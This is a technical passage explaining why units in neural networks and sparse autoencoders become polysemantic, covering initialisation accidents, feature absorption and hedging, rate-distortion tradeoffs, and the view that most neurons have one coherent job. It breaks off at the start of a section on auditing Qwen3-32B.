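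The threshold keeps rising because the row's length soon settles where growth and penalty balance. At that point θ equals Σₖ wᵢₖ² / Σₖ |wᵢₖ|, an average of the weights' sizes that counts larger weights more heavily. As long as the remaining weights differ, some are below this average. The gap between any two of them also keeps growing, so the weight that started largest is always the last one left if other features do not interfere.

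Lecomte and colleagues calculate that the number of nonzero weights in a row falls in proportion to 1/(λt)² and reaches one after a time of order 1/λ. They compare this prediction with a simulation of 100,000 units with λ = 0.00001 and no interference. If the unspecified constants equal 1, the number starts to fall at about t = 300 and reaches one at about t = 100,000. A weaker penalty therefore delays the outcome but doesn't change which unit keeps a nonzero weight.

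### When two features settle on the same unit

At the start of training, the total interference on a feature is of order N/m, so it is weak in a layer much wider than the number of features. Positive overlaps between rows also shrink exponentially. Interference becomes important again later, when two rows have few nonzero weights left and share one unit, k. What happens next depends on the signs of their weights on that unit:

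- **Opposite signs.** The overlap wᵢₖwⱼₖ is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the interference term has no gradient. Both weights keep growing towards size 1, and the unit ends up representing both features. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.
- **Same sign.** The overlap is positive, and gradient descent shrinks both weights. The pressure on wᵢₖ is proportional to wᵢₖwⱼₖ², and the pressure on wⱼₖ to wᵢₖ²wⱼₖ, so the smaller weight shrinks faster relative to its size. One or both soon reach zero. In this malign collision, a feature that loses the unit has to settle on another one.

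Lecomte and colleagues argue this part informally. They have strong results for a single feature without interference, but no theorem that covers all three terms of the loss together. In particular, they cannot predict how often the largest starting weight stays the largest when a feature loses other weights in same-sign collisions.

### The number of collisions

By symmetry, each unit is equally likely to have the largest starting weight for a given feature, so two features have the same first choice with probability 1/m. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features, which gives an expected number of collisions of

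N(N − 1)/(2m)

Three features that share a unit count as three collisions, one for each pair. With N = 256 features, there are 32,640 pairs, or almost N²/2. A layer of 256 units should therefore have about 128 collisions, and a layer of 4,096 units about 8. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 32,640 units, or about 128 for every feature. Even at that width, the probability of at least one collision is about 63 percent.

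Two weights have opposite signs half the time, so about half the collisions should leave a polysemantic unit, or roughly N²/(4m) in all. For 256 features, the two formulas give:

| Hidden units m | Units per feature | Expected collisions | Expected shared units | Features that share a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3% |
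| 32,640 | 127.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. They found that the number of polysemantic units followed the predicted trend, and they judged the factor of 1/4 to be fairly accurate. All weights ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so the shared units were easy to identify.

The formula for shared units is least reliable when m = N, because several features often have the same first choice. If we count units instead of pairs, about 40 of the 256 units should be the first choice of at least one feature with a positive weight and at least one with a negative weight. Features that lose a same-sign collision can increase the number of shared units by settling on a unit that another feature already uses.

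Lecomte and colleagues conclude that adding units cannot realistically eliminate incidental polysemanticity, since it can persist until the number of units, m, is about N², where N is the number of features. With 100,000 features, even N²/2 is 5 billion units. But 16 units per feature would reduce the share of features affected to about 3 percent, whatever the number of features. So if a large fraction of the features in a very wide layer still share units, this mechanism alone is unlikely to be the reason.

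### What happens when features occur together

The same commenter also objected that the result might depend on features never occurring together. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply if each feature were present independently with a probability that was not too small, and would probably drop to zero with frequent features and long training. The commenter also wanted an experiment that varied how often features occur together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing, but considered their assumption fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together.

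Suppose two features are each present with probability p, independently, and share a unit with weights 1 and −1. As in the earlier two-feature calculation, sharing adds an average error of 2p². But when both features are present, the hidden activity is 0, so the penalty is 2λ lower than with separate units. Sharing therefore adds about 2p²(1 − λ) to the average loss, or roughly 0.0002 for p = 0.01 and a small λ, so separate units are now better, but only slightly.

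Gradient descent may still not separate features that share a unit. Once the penalty has removed all their weights on other units, giving one feature a small weight ε on an idle unit lowers the error only in proportion to p²ε², but raises the penalty in proportion to pλε. For small enough ε, the loss increases, so the shared unit is a local optimum. Any separation driven by rare co-occurrence would have to happen earlier, while the features still had several nonzero weights.

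The commenter's prediction seems right when there is no L1 penalty. Bal's control experiment, which omitted the penalty and had as many dimensions as features, ended with a separate dimension for every feature. The experiment does not show whether sharing would also disappear with the penalty.

Accidental sharing of a unit is most persistent between features that rarely occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) instead attributes polysemantic latents to features that often occur together.

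### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

Lecomte and colleagues think that two of their simplifications matter little. Separate encoder and decoder weights would become similar during training, because each reinforces the other. Perpendicular feature directions that do not lie along the input axes would give the same dynamics after a fixed change of coordinates. But Lecomte and colleagues consider it unclear what polysemanticity means if the directions are not at least approximately perpendicular. This may well be the case for sparse autoencoders trained on language models, since the features probably outnumber the dimensions of the activations.

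They were more concerned about the L1 penalty, because ordinary networks seldom have one on their activations. They suggested studying other possible causes of the winner-take-all process, such as nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation. Many sparse autoencoders do use an L1 penalty, so in this respect they resemble the toy model more closely than language models do.

Latents in a standard sparse autoencoder pass through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so one latent cannot represent dogs with a positive activity and airplanes with a negative one. If it responds to both, its contribution to the reconstruction always points in the same direction, and other latents have to represent what distinguishes them. Lecomte and colleagues mention another way that sharing could be harmless. If two features never occur in the same context, the rest of the network can use the context to distinguish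 them. They describe a possible toy model of this but did not include it in their experiments.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, studied how random starting weights affect sparse autoencoders with ReLU latents. They generated inputs with several features present at once and controlled sparsity by adjusting each latent's bias during training. Their proof requires each feature to have a latent that starts out more closely aligned with it than with any other feature. With m random latents and N features, they find a latent for each feature whose starting overlap with it is at least about √(2 log(m/N)), on a scale where a typical overlap is 1. That latent's overlap with another feature could be as large as about √(4 log N). The first exceeds the second only when m is larger than N³.

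For 384 features, N³ is about 57 million, but Chen and colleagues used only 512 or 1,024 latents in their experiments with 384 features in 100 dimensions. They explain that the proof treats each latent as if it trained alone, whereas in practice latents affect one another. Once a latent has learned a feature, little of that feature remains in the error, so other latents move towards different features. The latents therefore cover more features than random starting weights alone would suggest. Recovery was incomplete in some settings, and fell when some features were much rarer than others.

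A count based only on starting weights may therefore greatly overestimate how wide a sparse autoencoder needs to be. The interactions in Lecomte and colleagues' network do not help in the same way, because the output ReLU removes the gradient that would push opposite-signed features apart.

### Telling an accident from a shortage

Lecomte and colleagues ask whether one can tell from the final weights alone that a neuron became polysemantic by accident, or whether one also needs a record of training. They do not know whether most polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

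Idle units are some evidence that sharing is accidental, because a network short of capacity has good reason to use them. In their network with 256 features and 256 units, 64 shared units would leave another 64 unused. Each shared feature has a capacity of 1/2, so the capacities would add up to 192 out of 256. The evidence is weaker in a sparse autoencoder, where a latent may be idle for another reason, such as a bias so negative that its ReLU never turns on.

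A more informative intervention would be to move one of the two features from a shared unit to an idle one, continue training briefly, and compare the losses. In the toy model, the loss would not change. If the features occasionally occurred together, the loss would fall slightly. If the network lacked units, there would be no idle unit to use, and taking one from another feature would usually raise the loss.

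Lecomte and colleagues propose a related method as a possible remedy. They would duplicate the shared unit, halve its outgoing weights so that later layers receive the same signal, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and resume training. They hope each copy would take over one feature. In their toy model, the noise would make the copies compete again for each feature. If the noise were independent, the features would end up on different copies only about half the time, so one might have to repeat the procedure.

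Differences in importance between features offer another test. Scherlis and colleagues predict that the most important features each get their own dimension, while less important ones share. In the collision count, every pair of features is equally likely to share a unit, so if sharing closely followed importance, that would be evidence of limited capacity.

If features share units by accident, retraining from new random weights should change which features share a unit. This test can mislead, because when there are too few units for equally important, independent features, chance also decides which ones share. Varying the number of hidden units, m, is a more specific test. If a shortage of units is the only cause, sharing should end once there are enough of them, whereas the number of accidental pairs should keep falling in proportion to 1/m. The initialisation method would also need to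 stay fixed, since *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that negative initial biases produced about as many monosemantic neurons as the best L1 penalty, with comparable loss.

Some evidence from language models suggests that chance is not the only cause. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that some pairs of seemingly unrelated features interfere with each other in several separately trained models. Researchers also have to be sure that a unit's features are unrelated. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may contain the same word. A unit that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank". If so, it would respond to both after every retraining.

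The most direct evidence would come from the starting weights. A researcher who had saved them could check whether each shared unit was already the one most strongly connected to both features before training. In the toy model, this should be true of most shared units. The check is harder in a language model because the features are hypotheses and may not yet exist in the layer's input when training starts. A sparse autoencoder trained on fixed activations avoids the second problem because its input does not change during training.

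## The view that sharing is the best answer to the sparsity objective

The third explanation is that, on some data, an autoencoder with mixed latents has a lower loss than one with a separate latent for every feature. A sparse autoencoder penalises reconstruction error and also limits or penalises the activity of its latents, and one latent that represents two features together can replace two active latents. An accident of initialisation can also leave two features on one unit without raising the loss, but under this explanation even perfect training would produce mixtures.

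### Two concepts that usually occur together

Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is either absent or present at strength 1. They occur together on 10 percent of inputs, and each occurs alone on 2 percent. A TopK rule allows one active latent per input.

With one latent for A and one for B, the autoencoder reconstructs either concept exactly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it can reconstruct only one, which gives a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.10. If the two latents represent A + B and A instead, the autoencoder fails only when B occurs alone, and the average error is 0.02. With three latents, for A, B and A + B, the error is zero. The best use of a third latent is therefore to represent the mixture A + B, even though A and B already have their own latents.

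With two latents, the mixed pair has lower error whenever A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B. Here the share is 10/12, or 83 percent.

If the rule allowed two active latents, the pair {A, B} would have no error either, so a mixture would not improve the reconstruction. An L1 penalty would still favour the mixture, because one latent along the diagonal needs less activity than two latents together, as in the earlier example with two coordinates.

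### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have described three ways trained dictionaries depart from one latent per feature. One is feature splitting, where a general feature has several latents for its special cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". They do not think such splits are necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a less convenient case, where there are latents for commas and for question marks but none for punctuation in general.

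In feature absorption, the latent for a general feature does not activate on some inputs where the feature is present, because a more specific latent includes the general feature's direction. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may activate on most words that start with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent then adds both "short" and "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

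Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few latents. A feature without its own latent becomes a small part of the latents for features it tends to occur with. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, added one latent to a trained SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had evidently included part of the style-sheet feature.

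None of these names fits the A + B latent exactly. *Tree SAE* calls it feature composition. Its example is a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle", giving the same reconstruction error with fewer active latents.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let g be the direction of a general feature and s that of a specific one, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. The specific feature occurs only when the general one does. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders with two latents, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

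| | Encoder weights | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | g − δs | g |
| Latent 2 | s | s + δg |

When only the general feature is present, latent 1 has activity 1 and latent 2 is silent. When both are present, latent 1 has activity 1 − δ and latent 2 has activity 1, and the output is

(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activity is 2 − δ. Full absorption (δ = 1) therefore halves the L1 penalty on these inputs without increasing the error, and latent 1 then responds to the general feature only when the specific one is absent.

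In this proof, the second decoder column grows longer than 1, which most designers forbid. If every column is kept at length 1, the activity of latent 2 rises to √(1 + δ²), and at δ = 1 the total activity falls from 2 to 1.41. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by 29 percent instead of 50.

Because the proof compares only autoencoders of this form, the paper also reports training experiments with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the full absorption solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. If the strength of the general feature varied, its latent stayed weakly active as a correction, with an activation of 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and zero when the general feature dropped to 0.75.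 Absorption was also only partial when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time.

A BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, showed the same pattern without an L1 penalty. The experiment allowed an average of two active latents per input, but the data contained about 2.14 active features per input. The SAE therefore had slightly too few active latents to give each active feature its own, and absorption reduced the number it needed.

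*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. It derives a threshold for the sparsity penalty λ, above which the shared latent is cheaper:

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Here k is the number of specific features present together, and α is the size of the part that distinguishes each from the family. A simple count gives the same formula. Merging removes k − 1 active latents, each with a penalty of λ, but leaves k differences of squared size α² out of the reconstruction. With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.375.

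### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They chose the first letter of a word as the feature because the correct answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's activations and found the SAE latent most similar to the probe.

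In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the latent for "starts with S" scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. It did not activate on the word "short", but a latent for variants of "short" did. That latent was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent, but about five times as active, so it supplied a comparable amount of "starts with S".

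The model also used that component. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but it had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

They then counted such cases only when the main latents did not activate on a word that the probe classified correctly and a single other latent affected the answer much more than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some of their own for two other language models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

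First-letter features are especially prone to absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so the latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" feature without error. In most cases, the link between a general feature and a specific one is probably less reliable, and the toy experiments suggest that absorption would then be partial.

Absorption also fits poorly with the usual definition of polysemanticity. The "short" latent responds to one thing, and the two features in its decoder column are related. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it would call it monosemantic. They would say the same of the main latent, because its failures are inputs that don't activate it.

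### Hedging and the decoder bias

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso attribute absorption to the sparsity term and hedging to the reconstruction error. They studied hedging with two perpendicular features and a single latent. The first feature was present on 25 percent of inputs, and they varied how the second depended on it:

| Second feature present, with the first / without it | What the latent learned |
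|---|---|
| 20% / 20% (independent) | The first feature only |
| 20% / 0% (hierarchy) | The first feature plus some of the second |
| 20% / 10% (positive correlation) | The same mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the first feature only under a strong one |
| 10% / 20% (negative correlation) | The first feature minus some of the second |

A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent has activity 1 when the first feature is present and 0 otherwise. The error is smallest when the decoder's bias equals the average input without the first feature, and the decoder column equals the difference between the averages with and without it. The column is therefore

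a₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] a₂

where P(2 | 1) is the probability of the second feature when the first is present. The coefficient of a₂ is 0 for independent features, and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the other three rows. For independent features, the bias contains 0.2 of the second feature, which matches the experiment.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in both correlated cases. This kind of hedging results from having too few latents, so it fits the scarcity view as much as this one. When 64 latents were added to SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, the existing decoder columns moved along the new latents' directions more than along random directions. The difference was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero in every SAE.

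### Too few active latents

Similar mixtures appear when every feature has a latent but too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five perpendicular features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned the features exactly. When another SAE started at this correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature they were correlated with during training. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative part of that feature.

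This result distinguishes the sparsity view from the other two, because the SAE had enough latents and started with no shared ones, but training still moved it towards mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the average number of active latents is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

Mixing features lowered the error considerably in a larger experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions. An average of 11 features were active at a time, but only five latents could be active. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the true feature directions. A researcher who compared SAEs by their error at a given sparsity would therefore choose the trained SAE over one with the true directions.

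The number of active latents at the start of training still matters. When the researchers began with an average of two and gradually raised it to the correct 11, many latents remained mixed. When they began with 20 and lowered the number to 11, the SAE recovered the features. A mixture that lowered the error when too few latents were active can therefore persist after the number is corrected.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing SAEs by the average cosine similarity between their decoder columns, because shared components make the columns more alike. In toy models, this similarity was lowest at the correct sparsity. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply below about 200 active latents, and single latents or small groups of them worked best as classifiers near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100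 active latents on average. The similarity curves are sometimes flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out very low numbers of active latents than at finding the right one.

### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello give a more general account. They describe an SAE by three numbers. The rate R is the average number of active latents. The distortion D, not to be confused with the decoder matrix, is the average squared error. The third number measures polysemanticity by comparing each latent's direction vᵢ with the true feature directions aⱼ:

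P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(vᵢ, aⱼ))

A latent that points along one feature contributes 0 to P, and one that mixes q perpendicular features equally contributes 1 − 1/q. P is computed for the encoder and the decoder, and the two scores are added. In the absorption example, the mixed weights of latent 1 raise the encoder score, and the mixed column of latent 2 raises the decoder score.

Let R*(D₀, P₀) be the smallest rate of any SAE with distortion at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀. Their first theorem is that R* never falls as P₀ decreases. Every SAE that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one, so tightening the limit cannot make a lower rate possible. For the same reason, the smallest distortion at a fixed rate never falls as P₀ decreases.

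The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but it is not specific to polysemanticity, since it would hold for any other score in place of P. It also allows for the possibility that monosemanticity does not worsen the objective at all. The argument that it does worsen the objective assumes that features are perpendicular, that each is either absent or present at strength 1, that there are no biases, and that encoder and decoder vectors are sums of whole features.

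Under these assumptions, a monosemantic dictionary with no redundant or false activations satisfies

D + R = average number of features present

Each feature that is present either has an active latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the output, which adds 1 to the error. The example with A and B has an average of 0.24 features per input:

| Latents | Most that may be active | R | D | D + R | P of the decoder |
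|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A, B | 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A + B, A | 1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| A, B, A + B | 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The last dictionary reaches zero error at a rate of 0.14, while a monosemantic one needs a rate of 0.24. Mencattini and colleagues call this kind of increase a rate tax. The table also shows a weakness of P. The last two dictionaries each contain one mixture, but the larger one has a lower P because P is an average over latents.

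They also work out when mixtures are best for three features and two latents. Suppose both latents may be active at once, and compare a dictionary with latents for features 2 and 3 to a mixed dictionary with latents for the sum 1 + 2 and for feature 3. The mixed dictionary has lower error when features 1 and 2 occur together, but higher error when 2 occurs without 1. Its overall error is therefore lower if feature 1 is present in more than half of the inputs that contain feature 2, which is the same condition as for A and B.

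A test of the tradeoff in trained SAEs used data generated from 20 features in six dimensions, with about 0.6 features present per input. The TopK SAEs had limits of one to eight active latents and a polysemanticity penalty of varying strength, and each setting was repeated with seven random seeds. Lower polysemanticity came with a higher error at a given rate and a higher rate at a given error. For fully monosemantic SAEs, the best combinations of rate and error formed a staircase, as the theory predicts, because such an SAE can only keep or omit whole features.

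Twenty feature directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the tradeoff appears even where the main assumption fails. The experiment is less informative about the cause, because overlap between the feature directions may have caused some of the mixing that the theory attributes to features occurring together. Also, if the features were independent, only about 12 percent of inputs contained two or more features, so limits above one active latent would rarely have mattered.

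### Co-occurrence or correlation

Mencattini and colleagues argue that mixing depends on how often features occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Two variants of the A and B example illustrate this, each with two latents of which only one may be active per input. If A and B are independent and each is present on 60 percent of inputs, their correlation is zero, but the mixed pair has a lower error than {A, B} (0.24 against 0.36). If they occur together on 1 percent of inputs and each occurs alone on 2 percent, their correlation is 0.31, but the mixed pair has a higher error than {A, B} (0.02 against 0.01).

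The second case assumes that latents are sums of whole features. If the second latent can point in any direction, tilting it 22.5 degrees from B towards A is best and reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0059. Under the original probabilities, the same freedom lowers the error of the mixed pair from 0.02 to just under 0.01. Features in a real SAE can therefore mix gradually, and the fifty percent condition marks only where a complete merger beats no merger.

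Leaving out the biases also changes the result. Without a decoder bias, the column in the hedging calculation would be a₁ + P(2 | 1)a₂, which includes a positive component of the second feature even when the two features are negatively correlated, whereas the experiment found a negative component in that case.

The experiment with five features also supports correlation as the explanation. The four features that were uncorrelated with one another occurred together in pairs on about 16 percent of inputs, yet each one's latent contained nothing of the other three. That SAE had a latent for every feature, and its sparsity limit applied to the average over a batch. The theory concerns narrower SAEs with a limit on each input, so the experiment does not contradict it. But the claim that co-occurrence matters instead of correlation does not hold for SAEs in general.

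### Features with overlapping directions

Most of these calculations assume perpendicular features, but a language model probably has more features than dimensions, so its features can't all be perpendicular. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that an SAE with enough latents recovers non-perpendicular features when these are extremely sparse and no two feature directions have a positive dot product, but that recovery can fail otherwise. In one of their examples, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. The input contains only the difference, 0.2, and the SAE returns strengths of 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction error is zero even though both strengths are wrong. The latents still have the right directions and are not mixtures of features.

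In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined overlap, correlation and hierarchy in one artificial dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents. The best SAE averaged an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features its latents matched, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear readout with the right training could therefore find the information in the activations.

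Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance, but their latents matched the features poorly. These SAEs choose their latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. This supports the view that the training objective and the recovery of features can conflict when the features' directions are not perpendicular. The result does not isolate the effect of the sparsity term, however, because the SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features.

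### Whether a mixture can be a concept

One reply to the sparsity view is that A + B may be a concept in its own right. In the example, 14 percent of inputs contain A or B, and 10 percent contain both. An equally valid description of the data uses three mutually exclusive concepts, "A only", "B only" and "both", and under that description the dictionary {A, B, A + B} has one latent per concept. Whether P is zero or positive therefore depends on which list of features the experimenter uses.

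Familiar concepts often combine several features. Bussmann and colleagues, cited in the absorption study by Chanin and colleagues, trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of a first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Few people would call an Einstein latent polysemantic, although it adds several features to the reconstruction at once.

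How the network uses the activations can help decide such cases. If later layers respond to A + B in a way that the separate effects of A and B don't predict, the combination has a role of its own. If they respond to A the same way whether or not B is present, A + B is a convenient shorthand in the SAE. The "short" experiment suggests that first letters are the second case, because the model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent when it named the letter.

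The reply is weakest for negatively correlated features. In their paper on sparsity, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could include a negative amount of Harry Potter simply because the two rarely occur together. It is hard to see what concept that combination would express.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to allow more active latents. In the A and B example, mixtures no longer reconstruct the input better once the limit is raised from one to two. Too high a limit also causes mixing, but in the toy experiments it left many latents correct, while too low a limit affected all of them. Under an L1 penalty, absorption remains advantageous at any penalty strength above zero.

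Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing the loss. They divide the latents into nested groups, for example the first 128 and the first 512, and train each group to reconstruct the input on its own. A general latent in the smallest group cannot rely on a specific latent outside that group, so it has to respond to "short" as well. But the smallest groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, which makes hedging worse.

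Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder weights, and hedging adds them. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues so tried to make the two effects cancel by giving a matryoshka SAE's inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 recovered all four features almost perfectly. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE that gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one scored better on several measures than both standard SAEs and ordinary matryoshka SAEs.

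Other designs give the dictionary an explicit structure. *Tree SAE* arranges latents in a hierarchy, and *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites another method that learns the latents and the links between general and specific ones together. *C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to sparsity terms that treat each input separately. It adds a term for consistency across inputs and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. Cui and colleagues instead change the reconstruction error, giving less weight to input dimensions that mix more features.

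An improvement like the one *C²R* reports does not conflict with the monotonicity theorem, which compares the best possible SAEs under each set of limits. A trained SAE may fall short of the best, and a better method can then reduce mixing without increasing the rate or error. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that once an SAE is optimal, only changing the training data can make it less polysemantic at the same rate and error. One could test this by training SAEs on text selected so that two features seldom occur together. If the sparsity objective causes a latent to mix those features, the latent should split into two on the new data, with the width and the number of active latents unchanged.

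## The view that most neurons already have one coherent job

The three explanations so far give different causes for why many units mix unrelated features. In the October essay, Cammarata disputes that they do, and argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons already have one main job. The evidence comes from image classifiers and language models rather than sparse autoencoders, but the hidden layers of language models are usually overcomplete too.

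### The hidden layer of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, alternates attention layers with small two-layer networks called MLP blocks. An MLP block has the same encoder and decoder form as an autoencoder. Its input x is the residual stream, a list of d numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Its m hidden units are the model's neurons. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 3,072 neurons in each block and 768 numbers in the stream.

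An MLP block is trained to add whatever helps the model predict the next word, not to reproduce its input, and usually there is no penalty on its activity. The argument that sharing lowers a sparsity penalty therefore does not apply to it directly, although a shortage of neurons or an accident of initialisation could still cause sharing. When a sparse autoencoder reads the hidden layer of an MLP block, as in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, the block's m neurons become the autoencoder's d inputs.

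Many recent language models use a gated neuron, which multiplies two readings of the stream:

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Readings of 3 and 2 give an activation of about 5.7, while readings of 3 and −2 give about −5.7. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in either the positive or the negative direction, and these directions are its poles.

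### The evidence that neurons were illegible

Two results from 2023 persuaded many researchers that neurons were a poor unit of study. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated interpretability project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

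The older evidence came from InceptionV1, which had an uninterpretable last layer and a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

### Rereading the image classifier

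Cammarata now rejects that reading of the car circuit because no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. To see how one could, suppose a car adds 0.3 to each of ten dog neurons, while a dog activates two of them at strength 1. The ten activations add up to 3 for a car and 2 for a dog, so a later neuron could detect cars by adding all ten and subtracting 2.5. If the network stored cars this way, some neuron should have weights that pick out the combination, but Cammarata reports that none does. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

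The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. One could test this by checking whether the neuron responds to V shapes without cats or cars, and to cats and cars with the V removed.

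The strongest evidence is the retrained InceptionV1, which included later changes meant to help deep layers learn. Between 99 and 100 percent of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames architectural problems for making the original's late layers overflow, and weak tools for making them look even harder to interpret.

The result is weaker evidence that networks never share neurons for lack of room, because InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 image classes, enough for one per class. Cammarata ran a better test by training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found them broadly legible at every size. In the smaller networks, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons covered specific kinds. If networks shared neurons for lack of room, we would expect the smaller ones to have more neurons that mix unrelated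 things.

That view can accommodate some of this coarsening. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network with too few dimensions sometimes stored only the sum of two features, and it dropped features that were too common or too unimportant to share a dimension. A car neuron that ignores the make of the car has lost some detail in a similar way. But features in the toy networks usually shared dimensions when they were rare, and each ImageNet class appears in only about one training image in a thousand. If the smaller networks contain few mixtures of unrelated features, the toy models leave out something important about how image classifiers learn.

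### Neurons that grow offshoots

Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on a job related to its first, then another related to the second. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

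Recursive generalization differs from the accident that Lecomte and colleagues describe, in which random starting weights link two features to the same neuron from the beginning. If a neuron grows by recursive generalization, its second job should appear later than its first and be related to it. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training can therefore distinguish the two explanations. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They expanded to related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

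Recursive generalization could also explain why Gong and colleagues found the same seemingly unrelated pairs of features interfering in several separately trained models. If a chain of related features connects the two, different models could learn the same chain. But an observer can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps, and so might propose a chain that the models never learned. Following a neuron as it develops reduces this risk because the observer can check whether the intermediate steps occurred.

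### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, produced these estimates for Cammarata:

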